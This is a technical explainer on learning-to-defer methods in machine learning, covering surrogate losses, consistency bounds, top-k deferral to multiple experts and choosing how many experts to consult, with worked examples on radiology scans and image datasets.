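They attribute the decline under both losses to the thinly spread targets. That explanation fits the softmax but not one-vs-all, whose optimal score for a label is its log-odds regardless of the number of experts. Yet one-vs-all declined far more, and a more likely cause is that the labels and experts share one network, so 20 predictions about experts compete with the classifier for the network's capacity.

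### Keeping the classifier sharp

Narasimhan and colleagues train without the fee (β = 0), estimate the label probabilities and the expert's chance of error, and add the fee only when the system has to decide. The system answers if one minus the top probability is below the expert's chance of error plus β. On the example scan with a fee of 0.25, 0.40 is below 0.20 + 0.25, so the system answers. The same trained model works for any fee, but its estimates must be accurate, whereas a surrogate only needs to put the scores in the right order. Their other remedy freezes the classifier and retrains only the score for "defer" with the fee included.

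In *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) use a single round of training. The Bayes-optimal rule compares the expert only with the best label, so the loss doesn't need to add β to the other labels. The best label isn't known in advance, so their loss adds β to whichever label currently scores highest. In the example with a certain label, a fee of 0.1 and an expert who is always wrong, the label's target share rises from 0.10 to 1.

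The PiCCE method in the table, from the 2026 paper, does something similar for experts. On each training example, it keeps only the highest-scoring expert among those who answered correctly, so the total weight is at most 2 however many experts there are. A simpler version would keep the highest-scoring expert overall and count that expert only if correct. This doesn't work because the loss jumps whenever a correct expert overtakes a wrong one for the highest score, and surrogates are meant to remove such jumps.

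Both remedies give up convexity, because picking the highest score puts a downward kink in the loss wherever two scores tie. PiCCE's proof of consistency also assumes that the best expert adds more to any group of colleagues than another expert would. This fails if, for example, expert A is right on 60% of cases, C is right on most of those cases and no others, and B is right on only 50%, including every case that both A and C miss. B then adds more to C than A does. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary for consistency, so PiCCE may still choose correctly even when it fails.

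On Chaoyang, a set of medical images with real human annotators, the softmax surrogate's error rose from 1.3% to 3.4% when the number of experts increased from two to eight. The error of PiCCE with softmax rose less, from 1.2% to 2.0%.

### When no model in the class can match the minimiser

All the proofs so far assume that the model can give any scores to any input. A linear model can't, and Mozannar and Sontag proposed a second test for such cases. A surrogate is *realizable-consistent* for a class of models if, whenever some model in the class has zero true loss, minimizing the surrogate within the class also drives the true loss to zero.

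Their own surrogate fails this test, as do its extensions to several experts. When the expert is right, predicting the true label and deferring are both correct decisions. The loss, −log q_y − log q_defer, is still at least about 1.39, because the two probabilities sum to at most 1, and it is higher if the system strongly favors one option. So a linear model can lower the surrogate by balancing these two equally good options, even if that makes some of its decisions on other examples wrong.

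In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 random synthetic datasets, each with two groups of data points, and paired a linear model with an expert suited to one group. The consistent surrogate did no better than training the classifier and the deferral rule separately. A variant that ignored the true label whenever the expert was right beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. However, that variant is not consistent. If the top label has a probability of 0.9 and the expert is right half the time, regardless of the label, the variant gives the label a weight of 0.45 and the expert a weight of 0.5, so the system defers and errs 50% of the time instead of 10%.

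In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used their exact integer program for small datasets and designed a new surrogate, *RealizableSurrogate*, for larger ones. The surrogate is proportional to −log(q_y + q_defer) when the expert is right and to −log q_y when the expert is wrong. When the expert is right, either predicting the correct label or deferring can therefore bring the loss to zero. Both methods outperformed the earlier surrogates in their experiments.

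RealizableSurrogate is not convex, and on noisy inputs it can choose wrongly. Suppose two labels have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the expert is right 65% of the time whichever label is true. The expected loss is smallest when the model gives the labels shares of 0.45 and 0.26 and gives "defer" 0.29. The system therefore predicts the first label and errs 40% of the time, although deferring would reduce the error rate to 35%.

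Mao, Mohri and Zhong obtained both kinds of consistency together in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024). A simple formula shows that the two are compatible:

loss = 1 − q_y − (1 − μ) q_defer

This loss is the average cost of a system that picks an option at random, with the softmax shares as its probabilities. Its conditional risk is lowest when the whole share goes to the option with the lowest expected cost, so minimizing it gives the Bayes-optimal decision, which here is to defer. If some model makes no mistakes, multiplying its scores by a large number brings the loss close to zero. Without fees, any wrong choice leaves the loss at 1/3 or more, so a loss near zero means almost no mistakes. Its drawback, shared with mean absolute error, is that it is not convex and gives almost no gradient to an option with a tiny share, even when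 that option is the right one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the question to several experts.

The hardness results still apply to all such losses. Realizable consistency describes what happens at the surrogate's minimum, and Mozannar and colleagues leave open the question of when a non-convex surrogate can provably be minimized efficiently.

### Rare specialists

Two-stage routers often choose between one strong generalist and several specialists that are better, or cheaper, on a small part of the inputs. Cortes and colleagues observe that a router trained in the usual way tends to send nearly everything to the generalist. Showing the model more examples of rare classes is the standard remedy for imbalance, but here it would change the input distribution and therefore the problem.

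MILD, a method from Cortes and colleagues, changes how large a lead each entity must have. The loss for an entity that should win is zero only if its score leads by at least a margin ρ_j, and it grows in proportion as the lead shrinks. A lead of 0.5 removes the whole penalty when the margin is 0.5, but only a quarter of it when the margin is 2. A larger margin improves the guarantee for new data but makes the training loss harder to reduce. Because margins are set separately, an engineer can require a larger lead for an entity with few examples. Cortes and colleagues tested MILD on four image datasets and on sending exam questions to language models of different sizes. Earlier routers had overused the expensive generalist on the exam questions, while MILD sent more of them to models with only 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters.

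### Experts who change over time

So far, an expert's chance of being right has depended only on the input, but real experts get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites as motivation a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues keep the softmax surrogate but let the "defer" score depend on time. The earlier derivation still holds at each moment, so the system defers when the expert's *current* chance of being right is higher than the top label's. One version of their system has a separate "defer" score for each step of a session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step and also receives the expert's record on the cases the system sent her.

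The researchers simulated experts from the accuracy curves of three people who had become less reliable or recovered as they labelled CIFAR-10 images. A system that ignored time reached 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% accuracy with these experts, and the recurrent version reached 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. Replaying the three people's actual answers gave similar gains, though with only 200 answers each, the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Withholding the expert's record lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from knowing the typical course of a session. The record mattered more when the expert departed from that course. The evidence for a similar gain on chest X-rays is weaker, because the researchers simulated the radiologist and exaggerated her fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

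A system that rarely defers also gets little feedback on the expert's performance, so it can't detect that she has recovered. Dang and colleagues address this by having the system choose at random on a small fraction of cases. In their setting, cases arrive one at a time, the set of available experts changes, and the system learns only whether the option it chose was right. The surrogate for each round excludes unavailable experts.

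They measure *regret*, the total loss beyond that of the best fixed linear model in hindsight, and prove that its expected value over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, this limits the average excess per case to about 0.1 after 1,000 cases and 0.01 after a million. The proof assumes that the surrogate's minimizability gap is zero and that the true excess is at most a constant times the surrogate excess. Cross-entropy guarantees only the square-root relation in general, so the theorem covers it only under further assumptions about the data.

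## A convex surrogate for top-k deferral

Top-k deferral assigns each example a cost for every entity, and several entities may be right at once, whereas top-k classification has one right answer per example. Montreuil and colleagues use a few lines of algebra to rewrite the deferral loss as a weighted top-k classification loss. Cross-entropy ranks labels correctly for every k, so it can then rank entities correctly for every k too.

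### From costs to weights

In the earlier scan example, there are three entities and k = 2. The predictor misreads the scan and has a cost of 1.0, the junior radiologist has a cost of 0.1, and the senior radiologist has a cost of 0.3, so the total cost M is 1.4.

The loss is the cost of the selected entities, which is the total minus the cost of the entities left out:

loss = M − (sum of μ_j over the entities left out)

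Now write each μ_j as M − (M − μ_j). The system leaves out N − k entities, so their costs add up to (N − k)M minus the sum of their (M − μ_j). Substituting this into the first line gives

loss = (sum of M − μ_j over the entities left out) − (N − 1 − k)M

The *weight* M − μ_j is the total cost of all entities other than j. It acts as the penalty for leaving entity j out, and it is largest for the entity with the lowest cost. On this scan the weights are 0.4 for the predictor, 1.3 for the junior radiologist and 1.1 for the senior one.

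With N = 3 and k = 2, the last term is zero, so the loss is the weight of the entity left out. Leaving out the senior radiologist gives 1.1, the predictor 0.4 and the junior radiologist 1.3, the same three values as before. With k = 1, the last term is M = 1.4. Selecting only the junior radiologist leaves out weights of 0.4 and 1.1, so the loss is 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1, which is her cost.

The last term doesn't depend on the scores, so dropping it doesn't change which scores minimize the loss. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of top-k classification losses, one for each entity, with that entity treated as the true label.

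### Removing k

The remaining loss still jumps, because an entity is either left out or not. Montreuil and colleagues replace that yes/no indicator with a comp-sum loss that treats entity j as the right answer. With cross-entropy, the result is

surrogate = sum of (M − μ_j) × (−log q_j) over all entities

where q_j is entity j's softmax share. In the exact formula, k appeared in the last term and in the meaning of "left out". Neither is in the surrogate, so one trained model serves every k. A hospital could consult two radiologists per scan on weekdays and one at weekends without retraining anything.

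Montreuil and colleagues note that the formula matches an earlier surrogate for choosing one entity, and the previous section reached the same weights by rewriting the single-choice loss. Their contribution is the proof that the formula also works for k above 1.

The paper's main text mistakenly justifies the surrogate by stating that the indicator for an entity being *in* the selection set is at most its comp-sum loss. An entity with a share of 0.99 is in the set, so its indicator is 1, but its cross-entropy is only 0.01. The proof in the appendix correctly uses the indicator for an entity *not* being in the set.

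The corrected inequality still needs rescaling. Suppose k is 1 and there are two entities with costs 1 and 0, and the expensive one scores slightly higher. The loss is 1, but the surrogate is about log 2, or 0.69, so it isn't an upper bound. Taking logarithms to base 2 fixes this. For k of 2 or more, the natural logarithm is enough. At least k entities outrank one that is left out, so its share is at most 1/(k + 1), which is no more than 1/3, and −log(1/3) is about 1.10, which is above 1. Mean absolute error is always below 1, so it needs rescaling for every k. Rescaling doesn't change which scores minimise the surrogate.

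### One step of training

For any weighted cross-entropy, the slope with respect to an entity's score is

slope = (total weight × share) − weight

as Montreuil and colleagues show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. Training therefore raises the score of any entity whose share is below its fraction of the total weight.

Suppose the scores on the example scan are 0.50, 2.0 and 0.49. The system then selects the predictor and the junior radiologist, and the loss is 1.1.

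| Entity | Weight | Target share | Current share | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Junior radiologist | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Senior radiologist | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.15 | −0.67 |

The true loss has a slope of zero here. The surrogate has a strong negative slope with respect to the senior radiologist's score, so gradient descent raises that score. With a step size of 0.1, the scores become 0.497, 1.936 and 0.557. Her score passes the predictor's, and the true loss drops from 1.1 to 0.4.

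The step also lowers the junior radiologist's score, although she is the best choice. Her share of 0.69 exceeds her target of 0.46, and the surrogate penalises shares above the target as well as below it. The lower score doesn't affect the decision as long as she stays among the top two.

The surrogate never reaches zero, even with perfect scores. The earlier paper *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) gives its minimum for each comp-sum loss. For cross-entropy, the minimum is the total weight times the entropy of the target shares, which is 2.80 on this scan, compared with 3.29 at the starting scores. An engineer watching the training loss should therefore compare it with the minimum rather than with zero.

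### Why the ranking comes out right

A single scan can be misleading because a good radiologist sometimes errs. At a fixed input, the expected weight of entity j is the expected total cost minus entity j's expected cost. The best shares are proportional to these expected weights, so entities with higher scores have lower expected costs. The k entities with the highest scores are therefore the k with the lowest expected costs, which form the Bayes-optimal set.

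In the hospital example with four entities, radiologist A has the largest target share, followed by C, the predictor and B. The system picks A for k = 1, adds C for k = 2 and adds the predictor for k = 3, and each of these sets is optimal.

The same argument covers the sum-exponential loss and generalized cross-entropy, whose best shares distort the weights but keep their order.

### Theorem 12 and the size of its guarantee

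Theorem 12 in *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* turns this into an H-consistency bound. Let S be the average total weight, which equals (N − 1) times the average of M. Then

true excess + true gap ≤ k × S × Γ⁻¹((surrogate excess + surrogate gap) / S)

The gaps are the minimizability gaps from the theory for two labels. The paper subtracts them, but under the definition in *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* they should be added. Γ is the ψ-transform of the logistic loss for cross-entropy, and of the exponential loss for the sum-exponential loss.

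The theorem makes three assumptions about the set of models:

- Regularity: the scores never tie.
- Symmetry: the set of possible scores is the same for every entity.
- Completeness: at any one input, a score can come arbitrarily close to any real number.

These are weak requirements. A linear model with intercepts meets the last two, because an intercept can move the score at any one input to any value. The model can't give every input its best scores at once, though, and that shortfall appears in the gaps.

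The proof divides the weights by their total so they form a probability distribution over entities. It then applies the top-k classification bound at each input and multiplies back by the total. The factor k comes from that bound.

The bound for two-stage deferral has one more term, the average amount by which the fixed predictor's expected cost exceeds that of the best predictor in its class. Training the router can't reduce this term. In the hospital example, suppose a better predictor would have had an expected cost of 0.20 instead of 0.30. The best pair would then cost 0.42 instead of 0.49, and this difference of 0.07 is less than the extra term, which is 0.10.

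The bound is loose. Suppose k = 2 and every scan has the costs in the example, so that S = 2.8. If the surrogate excess is 0.01 and there are no gaps, the bound on the true excess is 2 × 2.8 × 0.085, or about 0.47. That is more than half the excess of the worst possible pair, which is 0.9.

Most of this slack arises because the bound must also hold for data with close calls. On the example scan, the predictor can tie with the senior radiologist only if the surrogate excess is at least 0.17. With an average surrogate excess of 0.01, the model could therefore choose the wrong pair on about 6% of such scans, giving a true excess of about 0.04.

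The factor k accounts for some of the rest. The argument from Pinsker's inequality that removed k from the classification bound for cross-entropy also works here, and gives √(2 × S × surrogate excess), or 0.24. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* also states its theorem without k, but it leaves Γ unspecified, so Γ may contain the factor.

The total weight S is a bigger problem in one-stage deferral, because N − 1 and M both grow with the number of labels. In an experiment by Montreuil and colleagues with ten labels and six experts, nine labels are wrong on every image and each expert errs about 48% of the time. Before fees, M averages about 11.9 and S about 178. For k = 1 and a surrogate excess of 0.01, the theorem limits the true excess to 1.9. This bound is uninformative because the worst single choice has a true loss of about 1.

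### Which members are convex, and which one fails

Montreuil and colleagues index the comp-sum losses by a number u: 0 for the sum-exponential loss, 1 for cross-entropy, between 1 and 2 for generalized cross-entropy, and 2 for mean absolute error. Only those with u ≤ 1 are convex in the scores. The surrogate is a sum of these losses with nonnegative weights, so it is convex for the same values of u. For u between 1 and 2, the surrogate still ranks entities correctly at its minimum, but gradient descent may be less able to reach that minimum.

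Mean absolute error has a worse problem, because its bound has the same error as the top-k classification bound. Theorem 12 lists Γ(v) = v/N for this loss, which makes the bound k × N × surrogate excess. If three entities have expected costs of 0, 0.2 and 0.3, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the label probabilities in the earlier counterexample. With k = 2, the true excess can therefore again stay at 0.1 while the surrogate excess goes to zero.

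### M is not the only possible constant

Nothing in the algebra requires the weights to be M − μ_j. Replace M with any number a in the second step, and the result is

loss = (sum of a − μ_j over the entities left out) + M − (N − k)a

The last two terms again don't depend on the scores. On the example scan with a = 1, the weights are 0, 0.9 and 0.7. Leaving out the senior radiologist gives 0.7 + 1.4 − 1 = 1.1, as before.

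The value of a must be at least as large as the largest cost, so that no weight is negative, and it must be the same for all the entities on an example. It may change from one example to the next. The expected weights then still rank the entities by expected cost, and the surrogate is still consistent for every k. M is always large enough because no cost is negative, so it is convenient for regression, where errors have no fixed maximum. In classification, a can instead be the largest possible cost, which is known in advance and is usually much smaller than M.

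The choice matters most when there are many labels. Suppose there are ten labels, the true label of an image is certain, and one expert, who charges nothing, labels similar images correctly 80% of the time. M is 9 when she is right and 10 when she is wrong, so it averages 9.2.

| | Constant M | Constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected weight of the true label | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Expected weight of the expert | 9.0 | 0.8 |
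| Expected weight of each wrong label | 8.2 | 0 |
| Target share of the true label | 0.100 | 0.56 |
| Target share of the expert | 0.098 | 0.44 |
| Target share of each wrong label | 0.089 | 0 |
| Surrogate when all scores are equal | 220.6 | 4.3 |
| Lowest possible surrogate | 220.5 | 1.2 |

With a = 1, the weights are exactly those of Mozannar and Sontag's single-choice surrogate. So their loss, too, is consistent for every k.

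With M, the target is nearly uniform. No weight exceeds M and the weights add up to (N − 1)M, so no target share exceeds 1/(N − 1), no matter how certain the answer is. Learning this image perfectly reduces the surrogate by less than 0.04%, compared with about 71% when a = 1.

### What a flat target may do to training

For cross-entropy, using M instead of a = 1 adds to the surrogate (M − 1) times the sum of −log q_j over all entities. That sum is smallest when all the shares are equal, so it pulls the scores towards each other. This is label smoothing, which Liu and colleagues blame for the underfitting that fees cause in single-choice deferral. The extra weight on each label is about 8 here, whereas in single-choice deferral it was the size of the fee, perhaps 0.1.

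The value of a doesn't affect the start of training, because when all the scores are equal, the slope for entity j is its cost minus the average cost of all the entities. Later in training, with M, the scores stop spreading once the true label leads a wrong label by log(9.2/8.2), or 0.115, and leads the expert by 0.022. A network whose scores are off by 0.05 could therefore easily defer by mistake. With a = 1, the true label's best lead over the expert is 0.22, and its lead over a wrong label has no upper limit.

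M also changes which examples count most, because the total weight, (N − 1)M, multiplies both the slopes and the curvature. For the three entities with fees of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, the total weight is 0.8 if all three read a scan correctly and 6.8 if all three misread it, although the differences in cost are the same in both cases. With a constant a, the scans that more entities get right have more weight instead. Montreuil and colleagues train with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts its step sizes to the typical size of the gradient. This cancels out a total weight that is large across all examples, but not the differences in weight between examples.

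M sometimes gives a sharper target than a = 1. When the three entities all read a scan correctly, M is 0.4 and the target shares are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.13, compared with 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27 for a = 1. M should therefore do little harm in two-stage deferral with a few accurate entities. The largest cost on each example always gives a target at least as sharp as M does, because it is the smallest constant that keeps all the weights nonnegative.

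A smaller constant a also tightens the guarantee. The proof of Theorem 12 works for any valid a, with S equal to the average of N × a − M. In the experiment with ten labels and six experts, setting a = 1 reduces S from about 178 to about 4 before fees. For k = 1 and a surrogate excess of 0.01, the bound falls from 1.9 to 0.29.

These are predictions from the formulas. Montreuil and colleagues trained only with M, so their results can't show how much a different constant would help.

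### Experiments with a fixed k

Montreuil and colleagues tested the surrogate on image classification in both set-ups. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, with one label per digit.

| Dataset and set-up | Entities | Accuracy of each expert or predictor alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-stage | 10 labels and 6 simulated experts, each 94% accurate on five categories and guessing on the rest | about 52% |
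| SVHN, one-stage | 10 labels and 6 networks, each trained on three digits | 18% to 45% |
| SVHN, two-stage | 6 small networks, each trained on a random fifth of the data | 56% to 67% |
| CIFAR-100, two-stage | 1 predictor and 5 simulated experts, each 94% accurate on 55 categories and guessing on the rest | predictor 60%, experts about 52% |

Each experiment used one scoring network, trained with the cross-entropy version of the surrogate, and varied k without retraining. Labels and the system's own predictor were free, and the experts' fees ranged from 0.03 to 0.05. The results are averages over four runs. The baselines were a random choice of entities, an oracle that always chooses the best ones, and earlier methods that defer to one expert.

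They measured accuracy in three ways. *Top-k accuracy* counts an answer as right if any selected entity gives the true label. *Majority voting* gives each selected entity one vote, and *weighted voting* weights the votes by softmax share.

On CIFAR-10, top-k accuracy rose with k and beat deferral to one expert, as it had to, because adding an entity can't remove a correct answer from the set. Majority-vote accuracy is a better test because adding a bad entity can lower it. The best fixed k reached 94.7% by majority vote, far above any single expert's 52%. Its fees averaged 0.199 per image, and the five fees listed in the paper (there were six experts) add up to 0.20. The system was therefore consulting nearly every expert, so the result depends more on combining the experts than on choosing among them.

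Voting is an awkward fit for one-stage deferral because the k chosen entities can be labels as well as experts. Suppose two labels have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 and the only expert is right 40% of the time. The two labels are then the best pair under the top-k deferral loss. Their top-2 accuracy is 95%, but each label gets one vote, so the tie-breaking rule decides the prediction.

The flat targets may also explain why weighting the votes made so little difference. With ten labels, M is at least 9 on every image, so the best shares differ by about a tenth at most, and weights that close rarely do more than break ties. The version that chooses k for each image, covered in the next section, reached 95.53% on CIFAR-10 with both equal and weighted votes. On two-stage SVHN, it reached 71.56% with equal votes and 71.59% with weighted ones.

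On SVHN with two stages, majority voting with a fixed k reached 70.05% accuracy at an average fee of 0.41, compared with 66.66% for the best single network. The 0.41 fee exceeds all the listed fees combined, so this experiment must have used a different schedule. Consulting too many networks lowered the accuracy of the vote. For SVHN with one stage, the paper reports the same pattern as on CIFAR-10.

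Adding entities did no harm on CIFAR-100. Montreuil and colleagues attribute this to the lack of low-quality entities, since every simulated expert is 94% accurate on its own categories, but each expert also guesses on the other 45. A more likely reason is that random guesses among 100 categories seldom agree, so wrong votes are spread across many categories while correct votes all go to the same one. Real experts often make the same mistake on the same hard case, so extra opinions may not be as harmless in a hospital.

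They also tested regression, predicting house prices in California with six small networks that each covered part of the state. The best network alone had an error of 15.7 (the root of the average squared error, times 100). Consulting all six brought the error down to 6.2, but that figure assumes someone picks the closest prediction afterwards, which requires knowing the price.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the surrogate. The paper treats the k = 1 point on its own curve as the earlier single-expert method, but in one-stage deferral that method uses different weights, those with a = 1. Comparing the two sets of weights directly at k = 1, and then at larger k, would be easy and would show whether the flat targets matter in practice.

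### What one ranking for every k gives up

A model trained with a surrogate that doesn't depend on k has to learn the whole ranking, including the order of entities that the system will never consult. A flexible network can do this in principle. A model with limited capacity may get only part of the ranking right, and the surrogate can't make it prioritize the boundary between the k-th and (k+1)-th places.

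Minimizing the surrogate can fail to find the best linear model, as in the earlier example with three labels and one measurement. If the only entities are labels and a = 1, the surrogate is ordinary cross-entropy, which missed the true label on 5% of scans although some linear model misses none. The weights with M give the same ranking and the same 5% error. Theorem 12 allows for this error only through its gaps, which are positive here.

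Deferral to a single entity has stronger guarantees for limited models. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) reports that surrogates from 2025 combine Bayes-consistency, H-consistency bounds and realizable consistency, in both one-stage and two-stage training. For top-k deferral, Theorem 12 provides the first two but doesn't cover realizable consistency. That property would need a new definition for k above 1, because the lowest possible top-k deferral loss usually isn't zero. With labels alone, for instance, it is at least k − 1.

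### Later work on the same weights

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also gives lower-cost entities larger weights when training its router. It proves a consistency bound for deferral to one expert that holds for any measurable score function with finite surrogate risk.

Montreuil's group has moved away from a shared softmax for choosing one entity, arguing in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that it makes labels and experts compete for probability even when several are right. With a = 1 and no fees, each additional correct expert also makes the update larger. The total weight is 4 on an image that three experts get right and 1 on an image that none of them gets right.

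Their alternative uses one softmax to estimate the label probabilities and a separate yes/no output for each expert to estimate her chance of being right. At its minimum, the loss recovers all these probabilities exactly. Its guarantee for choosing one entity doesn't weaken as experts are added, as long as the weight per expert stays fixed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the loss beat the single-choice cross-entropy surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons.

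That paper defines and analyses the problem only for a single choice, but its estimates would also work for any k. An entity's expected cost is one minus its estimated probability of being correct, plus its fee, and the best set is the k entities with the lowest expected cost. The surrogate with M has the fees built into its weights, so it needs retraining whenever they change. With the probability estimates, the fees could change without retraining, as in the method of Narasimhan and colleagues, provided that the estimates are accurate.

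## Learning how many experts to ask

The same trained ranking works for every k, but someone still has to choose k. The top-k deferral loss can't be used to choose it, because the loss never decreases as k grows. If consulting no experts were allowed, minimizing the loss would always select that option, since its loss is zero.

### Experts who fail together

The loss also doesn't account for how the experts' mistakes overlap. Suppose that, on a certain kind of scan, radiologists A and B are each right 80% of the time, and are always right or wrong together. Radiologist C is right 70% of the time, independently of the other two. None of them charges a fee, so the expected costs of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3.

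With k = 2, the top-k deferral loss is lower for A and B (0.4) than for A and C (0.5). But A and B fail on the same scans, so at least one of them is right on only 80%. A and C both fail on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of scans, so at least one of them is right on 94%.

A better surrogate would not help, because A and B are the Bayes-optimal pair for this loss. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are correlated, so the expected loss depends only on each expert's own error rate.

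At least one of A and C is right on 94% of scans, but this is useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. If the question is yes or no, A and C disagree on 38% of scans, and A is right in 24 of every 38 disagreements. Always siding with A gives 80% accuracy, the same as asking A alone. C helps if the hospital can settle disagreements, for example with another test.

### A price for size

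In *Cardinality-Aware Set Prediction and Top-k Classification*, Cortes and colleagues use a loss that can choose the size of a set of labels. Mao and colleagues had introduced the idea in a paper earlier in 2024. The loss is

loss = (1 if the set misses the true label, otherwise 0) + λ × price(size)

The number λ sets how much the set's size matters compared with accuracy. The size penalty can be the size itself or its logarithm. Adding a label increases the penalty but may remove the error, so a larger set can have a lower loss.

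The classifier that ranks the labels stays fixed, and a second model, the *size model*, scores each candidate size. The system uses the size with the highest score, so choosing a size is like deferring to a single entity, with sizes in place of entities.

Each training example supplies a cost for every size at once. Suppose the candidate sizes are 1, 2 and 3, the price is the size itself and λ is 0.15. If the true finding is second in the ranking, the costs are 1.15, 0.30 and 0.45. The surrogate has the same form as the one for deferring to a single entity:

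surrogate = sum of (1 − cost of the size) × (−log share of the size) over all candidate sizes

Each size's share is its softmax output among the sizes. To keep the weights from going negative, Cortes and colleagues divide every cost by the largest possible cost, which is 1.45 here. The best shares are then proportional to one minus the expected scaled cost, so the size with the lowest expected cost gets the highest score.

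In an invented example, the three most likely findings on an easy scan have probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. On a hard scan, five findings have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Scan | Set size | Chance of a miss | λ × price | Expected loss | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Easy | 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
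| Hard | 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Hard | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The system names one finding for the easy scan and three for the hard one.

With this penalty, a classifier whose probabilities are accurate doesn't need a size model. Adding a label raises the penalty by λ and lowers the chance of a miss by the label's probability, so the best set contains every label with a probability above λ, or just the top label if none qualifies. The size model is useful when the classifier's probabilities are unreliable, because it learns from how often each set actually misses.

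### The guarantee

Theorem 6 of Cortes and colleagues gives an H-consistency bound for the size model. For cross-entropy and the sum-exponential loss, it is

true excess + true gap ≤ 2 × √(surrogate excess + surrogate gap)

When the gaps are zero and costs are scaled so that the largest is 1, a surrogate excess of 0.01 guarantees a true excess of at most 0.2. On the example's original cost scale, this bound is 0.29.

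The bound doesn't grow with the number of candidate sizes. For cross-entropy, this is because the surrogate excess of a wrong choice is smallest when the size model gives the best size and a worse one equal shares. That smallest excess depends only on the weights of those two sizes, which add up to at most 2.

For mean absolute error, the bound is the surrogate excess multiplied by the number of candidate sizes. This bound is sound, unlike their top-k classification bound for the same loss, because the system uses only the highest-scoring size, whose share can't be below average.

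The theorem takes the sets as given, so the size model can only choose among the sets that the classifier's ranking provides. This matters little for labels because exactly one label is true, so a classifier that ranks them correctly provides the best set of every size. Experts can be right or wrong together, so ranking them correctly doesn't guarantee the best sets.

### Smaller sets for the same accuracy

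Cortes and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets. The classifier was a linear model on features from a pretrained network, and the size model was a small neural network on the same features. The candidate sizes were 1, 2, 4 and 8. The penalty was logarithmic in the size, so each doubling added the same amount to the loss. They varied λ and compared the results with those from using the same k for every image.

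Accuracy here is the share of examples whose set contains the true label. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the method reached 98% accuracy with sets about half as large as those needed with a fixed k. On ImageNet, it reached 95% with sets about two thirds as large. Replacing the logarithmic penalty with a linear one made almost no difference.

A fixed k is a weak baseline, since thresholding the classifier's probabilities would also give easy images smaller sets. A fairer comparison is *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data to set a threshold so that the sets contain the true label at a chosen rate, but gives no useful guarantee about their size. Early experiments by Cortes and colleagues suggest that their method can outperform conformal prediction with enough training data.

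### The deferral version

Montreuil and colleagues adapt this loss to deferral in *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*:

loss = error of the combined answer + λ × (a non-decreasing function of the selected entities' fees)

The price of consultation depends on which entities are consulted as well as how many. The error depends on how the system combines their answers. It can be defined as 1 when none of the selected entities is right, as 1 when their vote is wrong, or as the size of a numerical mistake.

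Training has two steps. The first learns the ranking with the fixed-k surrogate. The second freezes the ranking and trains a size model with the surrogate above, which requires every entity's answer to every training example. Because this surrogate depends on λ, each value of λ requires a separate size model. Montreuil and colleagues searched over values from almost zero to 6.5.

They tested it on the California house prices, where the six networks' fees added up to 0.2.

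| How they measured error | Size chosen per house | Fixed k |
|---|---|---|
| Closest prediction (minimum RMSE) | 6.23, at an average fee of 0.156 and 4.77 networks | 6.21, at a fee of 0.2 and all 6 networks |
| Plain average of the predictions (average RMSE) | 8.53, at an average fee of 0.095 | 10.08 |

RMSE stands for root mean squared error, but the paper's appendix defines these figures as averages of a loss such as squared error, without the root. They are useful for comparing systems, so long as they aren't read as dollar amounts.

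The minimum RMSE assumes that someone can tell which answer is best, so it can hide large errors. Suppose a house is worth $200,000 and three networks predict $150,000, $198,000 and $300,000. The closest prediction is off by only $2,000, but the average, $216,000, is off by $16,000.

As with top-k accuracy, adding a network to the set can't make the minimum worse, so consulting all six networks gives the lowest error and the size model can only save fees. Here it cut fees by 22% with almost no loss of accuracy. The result for the plain average is more informative because a bad prediction makes the average worse, so choosing k well can reduce the error itself.

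The gains on images were smaller. With majority voting on CIFAR-10, choosing k for each image beat the best fixed k by 0.8 percentage points at a slightly lower average fee (0.192 against 0.199). On SVHN with two-stage training, the gain was also 0.8 points, at a fee of 0.41.

Part of these gains may come from the size model's stronger network. It processed the images with CLIP, a large pretrained model, while the ranking came from a small network trained from scratch. When entities vote, k can change the answer. If the top-ranked entity answers "cat" and the next two answer "dog", the vote is "cat" for k = 1 and "dog" for k = 3. A size model that recognises the dog can learn to pick k = 3, which makes it partly a second classifier. The house-price experiment avoids this problem because both models were small networks of the same design.

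### What training in two steps leaves unguaranteed

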